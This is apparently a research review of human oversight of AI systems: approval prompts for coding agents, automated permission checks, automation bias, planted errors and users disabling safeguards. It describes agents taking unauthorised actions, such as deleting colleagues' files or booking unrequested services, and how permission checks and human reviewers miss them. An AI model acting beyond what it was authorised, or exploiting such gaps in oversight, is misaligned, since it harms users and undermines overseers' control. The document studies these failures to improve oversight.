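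#### How much was due to fading attention

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, not a change measured within each person. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show each tester the command, which would help to tell these two explanations apart.

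A decline during the session also cannot explain most of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 80%. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work. Some may not have understood the command, or may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Asking testers afterwards what the command would have done could have distinguished those who did not read it from those who read it but missed the danger.

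#### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product and had a commercial interest in finding that the check did better. The gap is so large that a modest bias is unlikely to have reversed the result, but the exact figures are less reliable. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs. People who could lose their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, though the experiment did not measure how much more.

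The published results also leave out the check's false alarms, the safe commands it would have blocked in the testers' sessions. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that an older version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than a staff member wanted.

The software developer Simon Willison was persuaded that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), his response to Anthropic's announcement of the same title, he pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation that the system resists malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

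### What the user knows and the check does not

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three coding agents with automated checks. The agents' tasks included cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. These results are far worse than 89%, mainly because the requests left out the limits that the check was supposed to enforce. A request might ask the agent to delete a project's old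 files without telling it to leave colleagues' files alone. Across all three agents, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had retrieved.

A user knows many of these limits without looking them up. The testers in Anthropic's experiment lacked this advantage, because the project was not theirs and the command was obviously dangerous. The experiment therefore tested people on the part of the job that an automated check does best. An attentive overseer working on her own project might stop many actions that the check would allow. Anthropic accepted that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

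But the user can also supply her knowledge in advance. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's check approved 67% of the unauthorised ones under the original requests and 8% once the requests stated the limits. The share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. Writing "delete only my own files" once takes much less attention than checking the owner of every file at every prompt. However, the researchers took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user will not think of every limit beforehand.

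### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used the automated check. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, which dated from May and June 2026 and came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Severe here means 7 or more out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a live database.

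This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and some may have used standing permissions to exempt whole classes of commands from the prompts.

The published percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they cannot show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 60 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The percentages are consistent with the experiment but support it only weakly.

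### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. The company interprets this difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely and approve many actions by reflex.

But a high approval rate, like a hospital's low override rate, is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Plans may simply need changing more often. If users rejected only proposals that had something wrong with them, then

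$$\text{rejection rate} = \text{share of proposals with a fault} \times \text{share of those faults that users catch}.$$

A rejection rate of 39% would then mean that at least 39% of plans contained something the user wanted to change, and more if users overlooked anything. For attention alone to explain the contrast, individual actions would have to be faulty at least as often as plans, and users would have to miss more than nine in ten of the faults. That is hard to believe because most actions are routine, so plans almost certainly contain more for users to object to.

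Users may also pay more attention to plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and appears while the user is still thinking about what she wants, whereas an action prompt interrupts her after the work has started and often shows a line of code. The two rejection rates alone cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to attention. An experiment could measure this by showing some users a plan to delete a shared folder and others the command that deletes it, then comparing how many in each group object.

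Some of the rejections may not be objections. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, a user can keep planning instead of approving a plan, which sends her feedback to the agent for another round. Someone who likes a plan but wants to add a step would count as rejecting it. Refusing a single command is a blunter response, since the agent may still be free to try the same thing another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired.

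### Clearer prompts and fewer of them

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when prompts are short, clear and often important. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

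The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. The first figure is not directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because Yan's study made the overseer's task easier. More than a third of its prompts should have been refused, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and nobody needed to understand a technical command. These differences suggest that much of the failure in overseeing coding agents comes from the conditions in which people see the prompts.

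Reducing the number of prompts did not help further. For another 44 participants, an AI model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Seven of the ten prompts therefore deserved a refusal, yet participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause overload or habituation, in which case showing fewer would make little difference.

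In the group that saw every prompt, 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People approving by reflex would not have distinguished so sharply between the two. Many seem to have read the prompt and judged whether the action would be useful or harmless, rather than whether it was part of the task. Clearer wording will not stop overseers from allowing an unauthorised action that they understand and think is a good idea.

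## Training, accountability, planted errors and returned manual control

A tired or trusting overseer can answer a forced question or approval prompt without much thought. Her employer can instead try to change how she approaches the whole job by training her, holding her accountable for mistakes, testing her with planted errors, or regularly having her do some of the work by hand. These measures also take time, but they add no steps to most of the AI's answers.

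Many of the controlled experiments date from the 1990s and 2000s and used simulated flights and industrial processes. They are useful as history because they show how people share attention with a machine, but those machines were much simpler than a language model and their errors were easier to define.

### Explaining automation bias and letting people experience failure

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

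The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group also had to verify, but first learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

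The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omissions, probably because avoiding omissions requires watching the gauges all the time, even when the aid gives no alert.

Knowing that a machine is fallible doesn't seem to be enough to keep people watching. In another of Skitka's experiments, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students working without the aid missed 0.18.

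*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka's result suggests they can reduce it. The Pakistani trial cannot show whether training helps, because all its physicians had taken the AI literacy course.

#### What two missed alarms taught

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with direct experience. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its output by clicking to display tank levels, gas flows and recent trends.

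The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout an hour of training. For the others, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they learned about both. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly for the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

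| Result | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small, but the difference on the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance. The experience also had a drawback, since these students requested about a third more information while the system was working normally.

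By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned had almost caught up. They had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Training is therefore valuable mainly when the first failure would be serious.

The lesson did not carry over to the aid's other function, diagnosing faults. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

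Training by exposure would therefore have to include each important way a system fails. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for a language model that can invent a source, omit a requirement or misread a table. The test also began soon after the training, so it provides little evidence about whether the benefit would last for weeks.

More vigilance would not have prevented every error either. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at all the information that contradicted the diagnosis. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. People who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of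 it but misinterpreted it. Training for such work has to teach people to be suspicious and to know which test would reveal a particular fault.

### Making people answerable for their decisions

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for the evidence they would need. Automation may weaken that motive by making them feel less responsible. In Skitka's experiment comparing performance with and without the aid, students who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66) and omission (0.44). These correlations do not show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

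In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging, but the students had no professional duty to get the task right, which left plenty of room to increase their sense of responsibility.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that included automation failures. Imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers anyway. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. The researchers found this link only after the experiment,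 so it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

In Skitka's training experiment, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, may have cancelled out the benefit of a second person. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which left them less attention for monitoring.

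An employer can easily undermine accountability for accuracy by rewarding speed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. They argue for these measures but do not test them. An employer also cannot hold an overseer to account for errors that nobody discovers. Planting errors is one way to address this, because the employer knows where they are.

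### Planted errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Someone who rarely finds anything may stop searching sooner, and may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

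The effect is a problem for anyone overseeing an accurate AI, because the AI's errors become rarer as it improves. Airport screeners face an extreme version. They look at thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb.

#### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it had planted one. If so, she examines the bag again without the false image. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

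The method should help by making threats less rare and by showing screeners how well they are doing. In the earlier rule, *qV* > *C*, planting raises *q*, the chance that a check finds something. If one AI output in 1,000 contains a real error and an employer plants errors in one in 50, a careful reviewer will find an error about 21 times as often. This gives her a reason to check only if catching a planted error matters to her. Airports make it matter through feedback, compulsory retraining for low scorers and, in some places, rewards or penalties.

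*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners detected 79% of those hidden in bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of detecting these real items.

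This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real ability, but much weaker evidence that they improve it, because there was no comparison group without them. Screeners caught a growing share of planted threats over the four years, but Buser and colleagues point out that the screeners may have learned to recognise the images. The laboratory figures also suggest that much of the low-prevalence effect would remain at a rate of 2.9%.

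#### How many are needed to measure one reviewer

Suppose that a hospital wants to know what share of AI errors one reviewer catches, to within ten percentage points. If the planted errors are similar in difficulty and she catches each with probability *p*, the number needed for a 95% margin of that size is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.10^2}.$$

Measuring the catch rate of a reviewer who catches half of the errors would take 97 planted errors, and 62 would be enough for one who catches 80%. The hospital does not know the reviewer's catch rate in advance, so it should plan for 97. If she checks 50 AI-written reports a day and one of them contains a planted error, the measurement will take 97 working days, or about four and a half months. Her catch rate could easily change in that time. Narrowing the margin to five points would take 385 planted errors and about a year and a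 half.

Ten reviewers would together encounter 97 planted errors in about two weeks, which is enough to estimate the group's average catch rate and notice if it is poor, but not to judge individual reviewers. Airport screeners see far more images, and those in Buser's study each encountered an average of 345 planted threats every six months. At a detection rate of 80%, each screener's result would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

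Precise scores are of little use for ranking people if everyone's score is similar. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats were enough to divide screeners roughly into stronger and weaker groups. They advise using considerably more before sending someone for retraining.

#### Costs and misleading results

Planting errors can make reviewers more suspicious of correct outputs. People may miss rare targets partly because they demand strong evidence before reporting one. If so, making targets more common will lead them to accept weaker evidence and raise more false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms at the airport because the system recorded only how many bags without planted threats screeners had rejected, and many of those bags contained ordinary rule violations, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

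The feedback can also mislead. A screener who presses the button and learns that the system planted nothing may conclude the bag is safe, even if the suspicious shape is a real weapon. The same could happen to a programmer who queries a line of AI-written code and learns only that it was not part of a test. It would be safer to tell her that she must still check the line.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Airport screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), cited by Buser and colleagues. A reviewer who learns to recognise the tests can score well on them and still miss real errors.

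*EduPanel* (2026) shows that the share of errors reviewers catch in AI output depends on which errors are planted. The researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An employer who planted only large errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

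The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. If only 5% of the ratings were wrong, about four in five of their objections would be false alarms. About a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors, so the experts may have been more suspicious than they would be at work. A planted-error programme should therefore measure false alarms as well as the errors people catch.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' output, with missed errors triggering a break, a change of task or retraining. The results could show whose attention lapses and when. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study that used planted threats and found that airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload.

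Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may concentrate on passing the tests, and may resent being deceived. Announcing the programme in advance, as the European airport did, avoids the deception but still leaves reviewers under pressure. The employer also needs a reliable way to remove each planted error that a reviewer misses, because a false diagnosis left in a patient's record would do the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

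### Returning the task to the person for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short spell of manual work would restore attention. In three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing when the system failed.

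One group then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes before the automatic system resumed. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. Control groups left the gauges to the system throughout. The first two groups both detected significantly more failures after the manual spell than before it. The sessions continued for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for days or weeks.

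Manual work may have reminded participants how the gauges normally behaved, which would make a failure easier to recognise. It may also have broken the monotony or drawn attention to a task they had been neglecting. A control group that spent the same ten minutes on another activity would have helped separate these explanations.

The second version is attractive in practice because it interrupts only the people who need it. But it depends on knowing who is monitoring badly, and the worked example shows how slowly an employer would learn that by planting only one error a day. A simulator can produce failures much more often.

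Returning manual control is harder to apply to modern AI. Hilburn, in a study of switching tasks between people and automation, noted that evidence that switching benefits monitoring and manual skill was preliminary and came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Watching gauges is a continuous task that a person can take over at any moment, but a programmer who takes over from a coding agent halfway through a project first has to understand what it has written. It would usually be easier to give her whole tasks to do without the agent.

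### Preserving the skill that checking needs

A ten-minute spell of manual work may restore attention, but an overseer also needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Automation takes away the practice that built this knowledge, which is the irony Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them, and that novices may never acquire the skill. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

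A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues gives some reason for concern. Four centres had introduced an AI that points out polyps, and the researchers looked only at procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced the AI and 22.4% afterwards.

The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. The doctors did the later procedures without AI, which suggests that some unaided practice may not be enough to preserve the skill. The decline might have been steeper without that practice, and the study cannot show whether more of it would have helped.

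When the AI is good, practising without it lowers performance on the practice cases, though the overall loss may be small. At the detection rates in the Swedish screening trial, a clinic that read one mammogram in ten without AI would find about 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.4. Practice would make up for this loss if it raised detection in the other nine-tenths by about 2.4%. The clinic would also have to pay for extra reading time, since two radiologists read each mammogram in the trial when AI wasn't used.

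An overseer can also practise by deciding each case before she sees the AI's answer. She still benefits from the AI on every case, and her first answers provide a continuing record of her unaided skill. But she knows help is coming, so she may not try as hard as she would alone.

An experiment could compare these options by randomly assigning reviewers to do none, a tenth or a third of their cases without AI for six months. Another group would always answer before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers would plant errors at the beginning and end to test whether practice preserved reviewers' ability to catch the AI's mistakes. Based on the sample-size formula, comparing whole groups seems better, because few reviewers would see enough planted errors to measure a change in any one person.

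## User resistance and workarounds

Friction that helps people catch errors in a short experiment may fail in ordinary work because people resist it. Some may dislike the extra step but still do it properly, which need not reduce the number of errors they catch. Others may complete it without thinking or find a way to turn it off. Completing it without thinking is more dangerous because they appear to be checking when they aren't, whereas an employer can count how often people turn the friction off.

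### Whether dislike leads to abandonment

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review by Louise David and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Friction that makes people think will therefore usually be less popular. A low rating could be a sign that the friction is working, although users would also give a pointless delay a low rating.

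Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed for the article, expects the reaction to depend on the setting. He thinks professionals in medicine and law may accept friction, but that users of consumer products "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", however much those demands improve their decisions. The prediction is reasonable, but he gives no data for it. The article also mentions that participants in the meal experiment disliked the forcing designs. However, their slightly lower ratings followed a short paid task, so they are a poor guide to who would still be using the system a month later.

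Yang and Zhang (2024), in *GenAI Distortion*, found that students preferred a fast chatbot to a slow one even when they only imagined using it. They asked 175 college students to picture either a fast, seamless chatbot or a slow, laggy one, and the students rated the fast one as more pleasant (3.31 against 2.89 on a five-point scale). The students then judged five statements about AI, some of them false, and both groups made about the same number of mistakes (1.30 and 1.19). However, the description of the slow chatbot also mentioned poorer answers, which may explain some of the dislike, and the students did not have to catch errors in a chatbot's work.

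To find out whether dislike predicts abandonment, researchers would have to give people a tool with friction for several weeks, let them switch the friction off, and compare their early ratings with what they did later. The closest evidence comes from a medical device with extra steps that nobody intended as friction.

### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

The TRICORDER trial tested an AI stethoscope in British general practice. The device records a patient's heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and its software checks for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as usual (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*).

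After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. The 972 clinicians who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each. Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the trial, said in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic health records.

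These steps resulted from poor integration and did not make anyone examine the AI's output more carefully, so the trial is evidence about workflow burden rather than deliberate friction. It is still relevant because extra steps take up a busy doctor's limited time whether or not a designer intended them. The trial's protocol, published under the same title, let clinicians decide when to use the device, so they could stop using it without breaking a rule.

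It is less clear whether they gave up something valuable. Patients examined with the stethoscope were about twice as likely as other patients to be diagnosed with heart failure. But doctors probably used it on patients they already suspected of having heart problems, who would have received more diagnoses anyway. The randomised comparison avoids this problem and showed no overall gain. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

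Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia, commenting in Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, attributed the lack of an overall effect to low use, not necessarily to a failure of the technology. The trial does not rule out her explanation, but some doctors may have had a clinical reason to lose interest. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. A doctor who sends three patients for further tests and learns that two did not have heart failure may not think the extra steps are worthwhile, even though finding the third could matter a great deal.

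### Completing the step without thinking

Unlike the doctors, an overseer whose employer requires a check cannot stop using it. If she resents it or has no time for it, the easiest response is to do what the check requires without the thinking it was meant to prompt. She might tick the first suggested assumption, type "looks fine" in a box that asks for a reason, or enter a random answer of her own so that the system reveals the AI's.

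Driver monitoring is a well-documented example. Some cars that steer themselves on motorways require the driver to keep watching the road, and for years Tesla's cars checked this by sensing the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver can apply that force while looking at something else. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It concluded in 2020 that force on the wheel was a poor measure of a driver's attention.

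Designers of AI assistance face the same difficulty, because software can record a click, a delay or a written answer but not the reasoning behind it. In the experiment with questions about AI-written plans, Ghosh and colleagues found that people who revised their opinions more often were not always more accurate or less likely to over-rely on the AI. A company that counted revisions as proof of careful oversight could therefore favour friction that merely made people change their answers.

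Time pressure makes empty compliance more likely. Communications of the ACM reports that Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked people about their thinking when they used AI at work, and those who were short of time or knew little about the subject relied on AI more. These self-reports may miss times when people stopped thinking without noticing. Planted errors are a better test, because a reviewer who isn't really checking will miss most of them, however diligent her written reasons look.

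### Turning the prompts off

People can remove friction, sometimes with very little effort. KQED describes a laboratory study in which students writing with ChatGPT easily bypassed a guardrail the researchers had set up. Programming software often includes an official way to silence its prompts, so programmers don't need to bypass them.

According to figures published by Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. This lets the agent run the commands it covers without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can run programs and move or delete files. The share of users with such a permission was growing by about one percentage point a week.

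Most of these permissions were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run anything through an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers interpreter access almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, about 1.5% of users had written only narrower permissions.

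Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either run the agent with its prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This probably overstates how many people had given up on prompts, since a single click on a harmless command is enough to count. It is more informative that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

The figures do not show what was at risk in those sessions. Turning the prompts off carries little risk when the agent runs on a disposable copy of a project, but serious risk when it runs on a company's live database. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that users were tired of prompts. Still, the figures record what people did with their own work over time, which is better evidence of resistance than a rating at the end of an experiment.

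#### What removal does to the catch rate

Participants in most experiments on friction cannot turn it off, so the results show how well it works when everyone has to use it. Suppose that a prompt catches a share *c* of dangerous actions when it appears, and that users have turned it off for a share *r* of those actions. If nothing else would catch them, the overall catch rate is

$$(1-r)\,c.$$

If a demanding prompt catches 50% of dangerous actions, but users turn it off for 60% of them, it stops only 20% overall. A milder prompt that catches 35%, and that users turn off for 20%, stops 28%. The milder prompt would therefore be more effective at work, even though the demanding one was more effective in the laboratory.

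If Claude Code users who saw prompts were as inattentive as the 1,053 testers, and a quarter of dangerous commands came up in sessions with prompts off, the formula would lower the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 10%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because users who turn prompts off may be working on safer projects or may take the most risks.

Designers can also limit the effect of old workarounds on new work. When a user switches Claude Code to the automated check, the software suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores them if she switches back. A broad permission she once granted out of frustration therefore does not exempt later commands from the check.

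### When a workaround is sensible

Hospital barcode checks show why people sometimes have good reason to work around a safeguard. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on it and on the patient's wristband, and the computer warns her if they don't match the doctor's order. Poon and colleagues compared hospital units with and without such a system in 2010 and found non-timing errors in 6.8% of doses given with it and 11.5% of doses given without it.

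Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five hospitals used barcode checks on medicines. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, and found that nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded. Many of the causes were practical problems rather than carelessness, including soaked or missing wristbands, torn labels, medicines without barcodes, scanners that ran out of power and failed wireless connections. Nurses cannot always delay treating a patient in pain while such problems are fixed.

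A nurse can solve that problem by confirming the patient's name and date of birth and then overriding the scanner once, which still verifies the patient's identity. Some nurses instead scanned a copy of the patient's barcode kept away from the bedside. The computer could then confirm that the medicine matched the copy, but not that the right patient was in the bed. This also hid the problem from the hospital, because its records don't distinguish a successful scan of a copy from a scan of the wristband.

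The earlier rule, that checking is worthwhile when *qV* > *C*, helps separate these cases. Skipping a check makes sense when the check is very unlikely to find anything, when an error would do little harm, or when the check is too difficult to complete. A programmer working in a disposable copy of a project may meet the first two conditions, and a nurse with a broken scanner meets the third. These conditions can change, but "Don't ask again" applies a judgement about one harmless command to every later command of the same kind, including some the user has not foreseen.

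The rule can also mislead users who consider only the harm to themselves. In 2018, the US road safety regulator NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a device that suppressed Tesla's reminders to hold the wheel. Drivers had a legitimate complaint, because an attentive driver with a light grip could receive the same reminder as a distracted one. But holding the wheel more firmly takes little effort, and a distracted driver endangers other people, who had no say in the purchase. The nurse's patient and the programmer's colleagues similarly face risks from workarounds they did not choose.

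Employers can learn more from workarounds by asking why they happen than by forbidding them all. If nurses on one ward override the scanner far more often than on others, the ward may need better wristbands. If programmers turn off prompts mainly for commands that run tests, the software could drop those prompts and keep the ones for deleting files. A temporary, logged exemption would let people do urgent work without disabling the check for good. The case for enforcement is much stronger when people keep bypassing a check that is quick, reliable and able to prevent serious harm.

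### Whether friction mainly helps people who already like to think

Friction slows everyone down, but some people may benefit from it more than others. In both the meal experiment and the psychiatric study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, forcing worked less well for people low in need for cognition. Communications of the ACM describes research at Beijing Normal University on how 1,000 students responded to ChatGPT's answers. A general willingness to think hard mattered more than a wish to check a particular claim's accuracy.

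The people who gain least from friction may also be most at risk of problematic AI use. *From cognitive need to problematic use* (Kong, Dong and colleagues) surveyed 452 university students in two waves and found that those low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were more likely to report problematic use of generative AI. The link was weaker among students who knew more about AI. A survey cannot establish that low need for cognition caused the problematic use, but the results suggest that friction suited only to people who enjoy thinking would miss many of those who need help.

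One reply is that a wider gap can still leave everyone better off. In the meal experiment, people low in need for cognition also became much better at noticing the ingredient the AI had missed. Removing the forcing designs would have narrowed the gap by making both groups worse at this. The reply fails if people low in need for cognition lose time without gaining anything, as may have happened in the psychiatric study.

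Another response is to vary the friction. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a uniform approach may not be best. Communications of the ACM mentions a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that asks probing questions to estimate how much a user will rely on the AI, then intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. Behaviour seems a better basis for this than a personality questionnaire, because a person who dislikes puzzles may still be meticulous about her patients' medicines. However, heavy reliance is sensible when the AI is usually right, so a system that responded to reliance alone would often interrupt people who were using it well.

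A designer can also make checking easier instead of demanding more effort. The maze experiments found no sign that need for cognition affected how much people gained from a highlighted path, perhaps because anyone could see when the path went through a wall. Some apparent differences in personality may also be differences in circumstances. An employer cannot easily make reviewers enjoy thinking, but can give them more time or more training in the subject.

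### Whether it is paternalistic to make people think

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, noted on a statistics blog that researchers often recommend making people stop and think, whether they are sharing news, following an AI's advice or responding to security warnings. The results behind this advice disappointed her because they seemed to imply that people are "zombie-like by default" until a pop-up prompts them to think. She worried that this view hides the different reasons people act without thinking, and thought the harder problems arise when people reason deliberately from a mistaken belief.

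The heart-sound experiment probably had this problem, since a longer pause would not have corrected participants' outdated belief in the AI's accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly treat overreliance as a choice about effort, which gives people more credit than describing them as mindless. On either account, better information about the AI should often help more than an interruption.

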